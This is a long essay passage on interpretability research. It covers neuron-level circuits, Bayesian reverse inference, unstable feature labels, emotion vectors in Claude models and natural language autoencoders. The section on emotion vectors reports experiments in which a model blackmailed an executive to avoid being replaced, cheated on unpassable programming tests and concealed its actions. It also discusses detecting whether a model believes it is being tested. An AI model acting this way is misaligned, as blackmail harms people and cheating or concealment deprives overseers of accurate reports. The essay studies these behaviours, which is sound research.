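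Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons were unfair because they compared SAE features with the output of an MLP layer, after the layer's last matrix had mixed the neurons together. When the team used the neurons themselves, they needed about a hundredth as many units to explain a behaviour.

One study examined how Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than 450,000 neurons, makes verbs agree with their subjects in phrases such as "the athlete that the managers like". It estimated each neuron's contribution to the choice between singular and plural, kept the highest-ranked neurons and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating those 200 removed nearly all of it. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller.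 Part of this result came from a better method of estimating contributions, which helped neurons more than SAE features.

The team then asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those neurons into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the strength of a group altered the model's top answer in five of the six cases. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, led the model to name the capitals of other states. Across 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

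These interventions provide direct evidence on whether the network computes with its neurons, which the tests of the atomic theory don't. But Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense, so the tidy groups are little evidence about the other 234. They also concede that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

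### How clean are neurons?

The boldest claim for neurons comes from *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most apparent polysemanticity has ordinary causes. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, the median neuron in the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023 scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

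A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Counting poles makes the figure look better than counting neurons would, because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, counts as two clean poles. The estimate also depends on how weak an activation must be for a researcher to ignore it, and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges both problems and advises against taking the number too seriously.

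He is more interested in why one neuron comes to respond to different things. On his account, the range of things a neuron detects expands in small steps. One neuron that first detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might call the neuron an arbitrary mixture. He also returned to the famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks it detects a V shape that the two have in common.

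A determined researcher can find something in common between almost any two things, so a V-shape hypothesis is useful only if it predicts new responses, for example to Vs that belong to neither cats nor cars. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, *Media Monitor* reports, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that anyone can explain less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals.

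Goodfire's technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed in November. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. The team also traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output, then sorted the neuron's activity into "modes" based on these connections. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest.

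AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and the team tested the descriptions on new tasks. A model that read only the description could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its token-by-token predictions of strong activations were accurate enough to undo 73% of the reparable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

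The 95% result comes from the least demanding of these tests. A neuron that responds to American mountain states could easily pass as a "Colorado" neuron when compared against random text, because most random text mentions no state at all. Writing a text that exceeds the neuron's highest recorded activation is harder, because the description must correctly identify what raises the activation. The damage test is better still, because it connects the description to the model's predictions.

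Later that month, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a pseudonymous reply, extended the measurement of sparsity to 23 models. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 38% to 22% while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply also found that Tigges and colleagues had not counted one group of neurons that were active on every token. Including that group raises the share of active neurons that Goodfire's rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%.

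A few hundred neurons for verb agreement and 286,000 for a token are compatible, because the first figure covers one choice between two verb forms and the second covers everything the model predicts. But nobody can read a list of 286,000 parts as an explanation. A dictionary describes each token much more briefly, but usually with a much larger loss in prediction. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to hold that loss equal.

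Some of the apparent cleanness may also come from the router. A neuron that receives only one type of token will seem to specialize in that type. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet tried this on the model that Goodfire studied, where the router depends much less on what the token is.

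### What a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons do to the model's output as well as what activates them. An MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, it makes "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention what the two topics share.

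They estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This does not show that 99% of neurons have one meaning, since a neuron could add one concept in one text and a different one in another. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. As with Lashley's rats, a function may be spread over many parts, but not at random.

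Neurons also have some practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used selected neurons to detect harmful text without further training. The neurons beat keyword and similarity searches but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they worked about as well as trained methods. The steering result is more relevant here, because the random dictionaries showed that a good detector need not be a unit of the network's computation.

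Older networks provide evidence on the other side. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image network, and finds that neurons explain less of what the network does and are harder for people to understand. This fits Cammarata's view that older designs produced messy late layers. When he retrained InceptionV1 with modern improvements but the same size and data, between 99% and 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. If he is right, whether neurons are natural units depends on the architecture.

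### If natural units exist

If neurons succeed as units of analysis, most of the third difference between networks and brains would disappear. A neuron, like a cortical fold, can be located without knowing what it does, so later researchers can return to the "say a capital" neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, and find that it has some other function. They can also follow it through training, as Cammarata does, without fitting a new dictionary at each step. They would be in Broca's position, but their units would have better borders than his, because the network's arithmetic treats each neuron separately, while no comparable fact makes a fold a unit of the brain's computation.

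Even if neurons are used as the units, people or algorithms sometimes still decide where one unit ends and the next begins. Tigges and colleagues divide some neurons into modes, and Arora and colleagues gather neurons into groups. Attention heads and the residual stream have no neurons of this kind, so researchers may still want dictionaries there.

The atomic theory would change the third difference in another way. If Peng and colleagues are right, and later work shows that networks compute with atoms, the training objective would be a way to find units the network already has, much as a face localizer finds a face area. A mistaken feature would then be a measurement error that a better dictionary could correct.

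The training objective defines the parts only if networks lack natural units. In that case, defenders of the argument from training would be right that features do not depend on anatomy, but they would have no reason to expect a feature's label to describe something the network does.

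## Naming features and the choice of psychological vocabulary

A feature that a network uses can still be misnamed in two ways. The name can fit the evidence badly, as "Arabic script" would if the feature were also active on most Hebrew text. Or it can fit the evidence well but come from the wrong vocabulary. For example, a feature might be active on exactly the passages that readers call desperate, while the network uses it to track how few options are left. More examples would expose the first mistake but might never expose the second, because each new example could fit both descriptions.

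### Reasoning backwards from activity

Brain-imaging researchers usually start from a task, such as reading words, and record which regions become active. Many then reason in the opposite direction, concluding that a new task involves some process because it activates a region that earlier studies linked to that process. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, called this *reverse inference* and admitted that he did it too. In one of his examples, players in an economic game could punish others who had cheated them. Punishing activated the striatum, which earlier work had linked to reward, so the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. Another team found more activity in the striatum in rats suckling pups than in rats given cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

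Neither conclusion follows logically, because other processes could activate the same region. The activity is still evidence, however, and Bayes' theorem gives its strength:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(active, given the process) / P(active, without the process)

The ratio on the right is the *Bayes factor*. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and anything above 10 is strong.

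Poldrack estimated the factor for the well-known claim that activity in Broca's area indicates language processing. He used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted how many reported activity within a 20-millimetre cube in that area.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

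The area was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.3. Seeing the area active should therefore raise a 50% estimate that language is involved to 69%. Only 27% of the comparisons in the database concerned language, so most of those that activated the area (199 of 365) were about something else.

The factor was higher for smaller regions, at 4.5 for a 4-millimetre cube at the same spot and 1.7 for a 40-millimetre cube. The fold that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube.

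### The same calculation for a feature

A feature can be far more selective than Broca's area and still be an unreliable sign that a concept is present. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of the tokens that involve a concept and on 0.1% of all other tokens, which gives a Bayes factor of 900. The fraction of its active tokens that involve the concept still depends on how common the concept is.

| Per million tokens | Concept on 1 token in 10,000 | Concept on 1 token in 100 |
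|---|---|---|
| Tokens with the concept | 100 | 10,000 |
| Of these, feature active | 90 | 9,000 |
| Feature active without the concept | 1,000 | 990 |
| Share of active tokens with the concept | 8% | 90% |

The feature and its error rates are the same in both columns. A researcher using the feature to watch for a rare behaviour, such as deception, would get about eleven false alarms for every real case.

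The Arabic-script feature is even more selective. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, which implies a Bayes factor of about 3,300. If the text had contained a tenth as much Arabic and the feature's error rates had stayed the same, the 81% would have fallen to about 30%.

Researchers who study networks can measure these rates much better than Poldrack could. He depended on experiments other people had chosen to run and publish, and he listed the resulting bias as an open question. Anyone with a model and its dictionary can count a feature's activations over a hundred million tokens, with almost no sampling error, and can repeat the count for strong activations alone.

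To measure how often a feature activates without its concept, someone has to decide which tokens involve the concept. Character codes identify Arabic script, but another model usually has to judge whether a token involves deception. The judge's false alarms, like the feature's, can outnumber its correct detections when the concept is rare. If the judge wrongly marks one token in 1,000 and the concept occurs once in 10,000, most of the tokens it marks will not involve the concept. The feature's false-alarm rate also varies with the text. A deception feature might rarely activate on recipes but often activate on crime novels that contain no lies, so a rate measured on one collection may not hold for another.

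### Neuron 221

The choice of text can change the label as well as its error rate. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran more than 620,000 sentences from four collections through Google's 2018 language model BERT, then read the ten sentences from each collection that most activated a given neuron. On questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about what a song means. On one set of Wikipedia passages, it seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that open with a date. On novels, its top sentences described people taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

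Any of these patterns would have made a convincing label. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences had been selected by the model's activations or by chance. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of the sets chosen at random. But the average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in BERT's activation space also produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of their sets.

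Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this geometrically. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together in BERT's activation space, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences from one dataset that lie furthest along any direction tend to come from one corner of that region, so they resemble one another. The annotator then describes that corner and mistakes it for the meaning of the direction. The researchers found some directions along which a word grew steadily more or less common in more than one dataset, and they recommend testing every label on several datasets.

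This experiment predates dictionary features, and its "neurons" were entries in the output vector of BERT's last layer, not the MLP neurons that researchers have recently returned to. It therefore doesn't show that today's labels are equally unstable. But the explanation requires only that similar texts lie close together and that collections differ, and neither condition is specific to BERT. Dorrell's feature for islands and beaches, which was active on indentation in computer code, shows that dictionary features can have the same problem.

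### Testing labels that a model wrote

Labelling has improved since 2021. Many researchers now read samples from a feature's whole range of activations and check each label on fresh samples, as Bricken and colleagues did.

Fresh samples usually come from the same collection as the text used to train the dictionary and write the label. Testing a label on them can show that it fits only the samples the labeller read, but not that it fits only that collection. For example, a label about the meaning of songs might well have passed a test on new Quora questions.

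High scores don't show that a feature matters to the network, either, because near-random dictionaries and dictionaries for untrained networks also scored well.

Two of Tigges and colleagues' tests of neuron descriptions are harder to pass for the wrong reason. In one, an agent writes its own text to activate a neuron. It can try topics and styles that a collection of text lacks, so the test can reveal a description that fits only that collection. The other test uses the description to undo damage from an ablation. If a description passed both tests on several kinds of text, we would have good reason to think it fits, though we could still ask whether it uses the right words.

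### Which list of functions

Poldrack's figures for Broca's area depend on the choice of headings under which the BrainMap database sorted cognitive experiments, such as attention, language, memory, music, reasoning, space and time. Suppose that Broca's area puts items in order, whether the items are words, notes or hand movements. Many of the 199 comparisons that counted against its selectivity would then be cases of the area performing this function, and it would look unselective because the database had no heading for it. Poldrack thought the headings were too coarse to match the mind's organization and called for a detailed cognitive ontology, the list of mental functions that a science assumes exist.

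The neuroscientist György Buzsáki traces much of psychologists' list of mental functions, including attention, memory, imagination and emotion, to a textbook that William James published in 1890. Cathy Price and Karl Friston started the current debate about the list in 2005. They pointed out that tasks with no obvious mental process in common, such as naming pictures, reading braille by touch and deciding whether two words rhyme, activate the same regions, including one on the underside of the left hemisphere. Other researchers had named that region for recognizing the visual form of words because it responds more to words than to checkerboards. Price and Friston wanted a label that covers everything a region does, so that researchers could predict the function from the region and the region from the function. They suggested "sensorimotor integration" for this region.

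A label that broad is hard to refute and explains little about what the region contributes to reading. It is useful only if it predicts new responses, as is Cammarata's V-shape explanation of the neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts.

Poldrack came to think that the list of mental functions needed work. In *Mapping Mental Function to Brain Structure* (2010), he argued that the usual strategies of brain mapping may be unable in principle to find selective links between functions and structures, and recommended formal ontologies that describe the structure of mental processes. He and Tal Yarkoni later reviewed ways to use large pools of brain-imaging data for this purpose, including methods that extract structure from the data instead of starting from established categories. These methods resemble dictionary learning, but their data still come from tasks that psychologists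 designed with the old list in mind, just as a dictionary's features depend on the texts its makers chose.

Michael Anderson's *After Phrenology* (2014) gives a different reason for the mismatch. He argues that evolution and learning keep putting existing brain regions to new uses, so each region takes part in many functions. What a region contributes depends on which other regions are active with it. Rewording a single region's label would not fix the mismatch, because the description has to include those other regions. *How to build a cognitive ontology*, which proposes a task-based approach, names this many-to-many relation between brain and cognition as one of two major problems for ontologies that draw on neuroscience.

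Some philosophers think the mismatch between psychological categories and brain areas is less worrying than it seems. A complex ability may combine many basic operations, so we shouldn't expect the brain to have an area for tennis forehands, and the lack of one doesn't mean that forehands aren't real. Jonas and Kording's microprocessor example supports this view, because "Donkey Kong" is a good description of what the chip does even though it is a bad label for the chip's transistors.

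If language models reuse their parts as Anderson thinks brains do, even a carefully chosen one-word label will often be wrong. A feature that helps to express regret in a letter might also help to mark an error in a program. One way to handle this is to sort a neuron's activity into "modes", as Tigges and colleagues do, based on which other parts of the model drive the neuron and which use its output.

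### A study that began with 171 emotion words

Word choice matters most when the words are psychological. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and looked for each one in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write about 205,000 short stories, twelve for each combination of an emotion and one of a hundred topics. They told it not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through behaviour, thoughts and circumstances.

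For each emotion, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most on emotionally neutral dialogues, because those directions could reflect differences unrelated to emotion. This produced one *emotion vector* for each emotion word.

The researchers tested the vectors on text they had not used to make them. In large collections of documents, each vector was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. The researchers also varied a single number in a message, the dose of Tylenol that a user reported taking. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

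The causal tests are stronger evidence. The model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, which gave each activity a preference score. Scores ranged from about 580 for helping to defraud the elderly to about 2,470 for being trusted with something important. Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well a vector's activation without steering had predicted preferences.

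In another test, the model played an office assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of trials. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this rate to 72%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero. On programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time under strong negative steering with "desperate" and about 70% of the time under strong positive steering.

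Some effects of steering matched the meanings of the emotion words less closely. Steering with "happy" and steering with "sad" both made blackmail less common. Steering slightly with "angry" made it more common, but steering strongly made the model expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" but don't claim that the model feels anything. They expect that the same method would find vectors for hunger or physical soreness, and they warn that details of the stories may still affect the vectors. The vectors mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, no matter whose it is, and don't represent a lasting mood of the assistant.

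The researchers also looked for a lasting mood. A classifier trained on dialogues could identify which of fifteen emotions a speaker felt, even when the speaker was hiding it, with 76% accuracy, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it was barely active, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues and rejected it, whereas Gall dismissed skulls that contradicted his list of faculties.

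### Starting from words or from units

Gall drew up his list of faculties first and then looked for their organs. The emotion study likewise began with a list of words and then found a vector for each. Its method yields a vector for every word on the list, because one can always subtract one average from another. A list based on the four humours of ancient medicine would have produced a "phlegmatic" vector. The existence of the 171 vectors is therefore not evidence for the list. The case for the list rests on the later tests, which included interventions that Gall had no comparable way to make.

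Dictionary learning reverses the order by finding features before anyone names them. Nobody specified a feature for Arabic script in advance, so training might not have produced one. But people or models then name the features using the same human vocabulary, and a feature found without a list can still receive a misleading name. For example, the feature that Anthropic labelled "unsafe and risky code" reduced a risky behaviour whether researchers added or subtracted it.

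Combining the two approaches would give better evidence than either alone. *Sparse autoencoder emotion analysis in Gemma 3 1B* points out that the emotion study did not test whether a dictionary trained without emotion words would produce separate features for the same emotions. If the dictionary did produce them, the agreement could not come from the list.

### Emotions or situations

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers a rival description of the same vectors. On this view, the model represents its situation, including how constrained it is, whether anyone is watching, and whether it can undo its actions. Emotion vectors would then work because people describe such situations in emotional words.

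A small example shows why it is hard to tell whether a vector represents desperation or only the situation that goes with it. Suppose a model represents two facts, each on a scale from 0 to 1: how few options remain and how closely someone is watching. Stories about desperate characters average (0.9, 0.5) and stories about calm ones average (0.1, 0.5), so the difference is (0.8, 0). A vector in that direction will be active on desperate passages, and adding it will make the model act as if it had run out of options. Both results fit the label "desperate", but they fit "few options left" equally well. If whether the model hides something depends on how closely someone is watching, the vector will miss this because its second component is zero.

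The list of emotion words makes the overlap worse, since it includes "trapped", "stuck" and "safe", which describe circumstances at least as much as feelings.

Peiris supports the situational reading with results from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common, and vectors for negative emotions made them less common. A vector for the personality trait "perfectionist" had the same restraining effect as one for "paranoid", perhaps because both put the model into a situation that calls for care. Peiris also notes that steering Sonnet 4.5 with "desperate" increased cheating without any sign of desperation in the text, and that vectors for "hopeful" and "satisfied" became active as Mythos Preview presented an incorrect proof.

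The last two points are weak. A desperate person may write calmly, and people are often satisfied with wrong proofs. Peiris objects that the emotional reading is hard to falsify because a different emotion can explain each result, but so can a different situation. The proposed experiment is more useful than the argument. In some episodes, Mythos Preview concealed what it had done, and Anthropic reported the dictionary features active at the time but not the emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors barely change while features for concealment are strongly active, the emotional vocabulary misses something important about the model's behaviour.

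Goldenberg and Gross, psychologists who study emotion, argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) that emotions have two functions, interpreting a situation and then reorganizing how a person processes it, as when fear narrows attention and speeds up decisions. They see partial evidence for the first in the Anthropic study. But they find the consistency of the vectors suspicious, because brain imaging has not found a distinct and reliable pattern for each human emotion. One pooled analysis of hundreds of studies found that categories such as fear did not correspond to specific regions. They argue that a stable "fear" vector looks more like knowledge of the concept than like an emotion.

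On the second job, Goldenberg and Gross say that nothing in the model narrows its attention or speeds up its processing. This is partly due to the architecture, since a model performs the same sequence of operations for every token. But activations affect which earlier tokens the attention heads draw on, so an emotion vector could change which tokens those are. The Anthropic study concentrated on the model's outputs, as Goldenberg and Gross complain, so it didn't test whether attention narrows. Someone could test this by steering with "afraid" and measuring whether the heads concentrate on threatening words.

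### Descriptions in sentences

A *natural language autoencoder* describes activations without using fixed labels. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) start with two copies of the model they are studying. One copy receives an activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other receives only that text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation in the activations.

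Describing activations in words has clear advantages over labelling dictionary features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the outputs of sparse autoencoders are still complex and that researchers have to interpret them. A natural language autoencoder instead produces a description of each activation, which can be as specific as a sentence allows. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

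Some causal evidence also supports the descriptions. In one test, researchers used a system prompt to promise Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, and the model gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and converted the original and edited versions back into activations. Steering with the difference between the two made the model much more likely to give the odd number the user wanted.

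When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the system without preparation, some runs produced garbled text that the second copy could still decode. So they first taught the system to imitate summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, and the style of the summaries lasted throughout training. A psychological phrase in a description may therefore reflect the activation, the summaries or both.

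To test whether the text carries hidden codes, they paraphrased it, reordered it and translated it into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words. But many of the specific claims are false. For example, descriptions of a passage on Korean history mentioned a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Claims were right more often when they were about general themes rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens.

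The researchers could check such claims against the passage, but nobody can check a claim about what the model believes that way. To study whether the model suspects that it is being tested, they measured whether descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often when they should. Mentions were more common in safety tests than in ordinary use, and they rose and fell when the researchers steered the model towards or away from the idea. This is good evidence that the phrase tracks something. But the researchers had difficulty separating descriptions that refer to a test from those that only note a test's format. "The model believes it is being evaluated" and "this text looks like an exam question" may describe the same activation, just as "desperate" and "few options left" may.

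Natural language autoencoders therefore do more to improve how well descriptions fit activations than to improve the vocabulary of those descriptions. They replace one label per feature with a new description for each activation, but the description is still in words. The researchers raise the possibility that some of what a model computes can't be put into words. A system trained to rebuild activations from text would have to leave that part out or describe it with the nearest available phrase.

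### Human words for a model trained on human text

Psychological vocabulary may suit language models better than it suits brains. Brains evolved long before anyone had words for mental faculties, so Gall had little reason to expect their parts to match his list of faculties. A language model learns by predicting what people write, and people write about one another in terms of fear, pride and guilt. A model that represents desperation can better predict what a desperate character will do next. Later training teaches the model to play an assistant, and the same representations may influence how the assistant behaves. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, argues on these grounds that psychological vocabulary "can be genuinely informative" about models, and that refusing to use it also has drawbacks.

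This reply also weakens one of Goldenberg and Gross's objections. Emotion categories may be more clearly separated in a model than in the brain, because the model learned them from text in which people use emotion words fairly consistently. Even the "phlegmatic" vector might be a real part of a model trained on enough old medical books, and steering with it might make the model behave phlegmatically. The vocabulary of the humours would then describe the model correctly, even though the theory is wrong about people.

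The evidence that models organize emotions as people do is modest. The two main directions among the emotion vectors correlated with human ratings of how pleasant and how intense each emotion is, at 0.81 and 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues say this result doesn't surprise them and that a much simpler analysis of the emotion words alone might give a similar picture.

The reply also covers only part of what a model does. It gives a reason to expect representations of what people write about, but much of a model's work has no counterpart in human experience. One feature in the Arabic dictionary responded to the first half of a character that the model receives in two pieces. In Opus 4.6, features for numbers ending in 91 helped the model report a sum. Plain words can describe both, but no psychological term fits either. Later stages of training also reward models for solving tasks rather than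 imitating writers, which may produce representations that human authors never needed.

The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* compares the functional sense of "emotion" to "memory" in a laptop, which nobody takes to imply an inner life. It suggests that another word would cause less confusion but acknowledges that good alternatives are hard to find.

Experiments can test whether "desperate" is the best description or only a convenient one. Researchers could train a dictionary without any emotion words and look for features that predict blackmail and cheating. If features for an approaching deadline or a lack of alternatives predicted these better than the "desperate" vector did, and steering with them had a larger effect, "desperate" would only be a convenient label for the situation. The emotion word would be justified if its vector still did better across very different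 situations.
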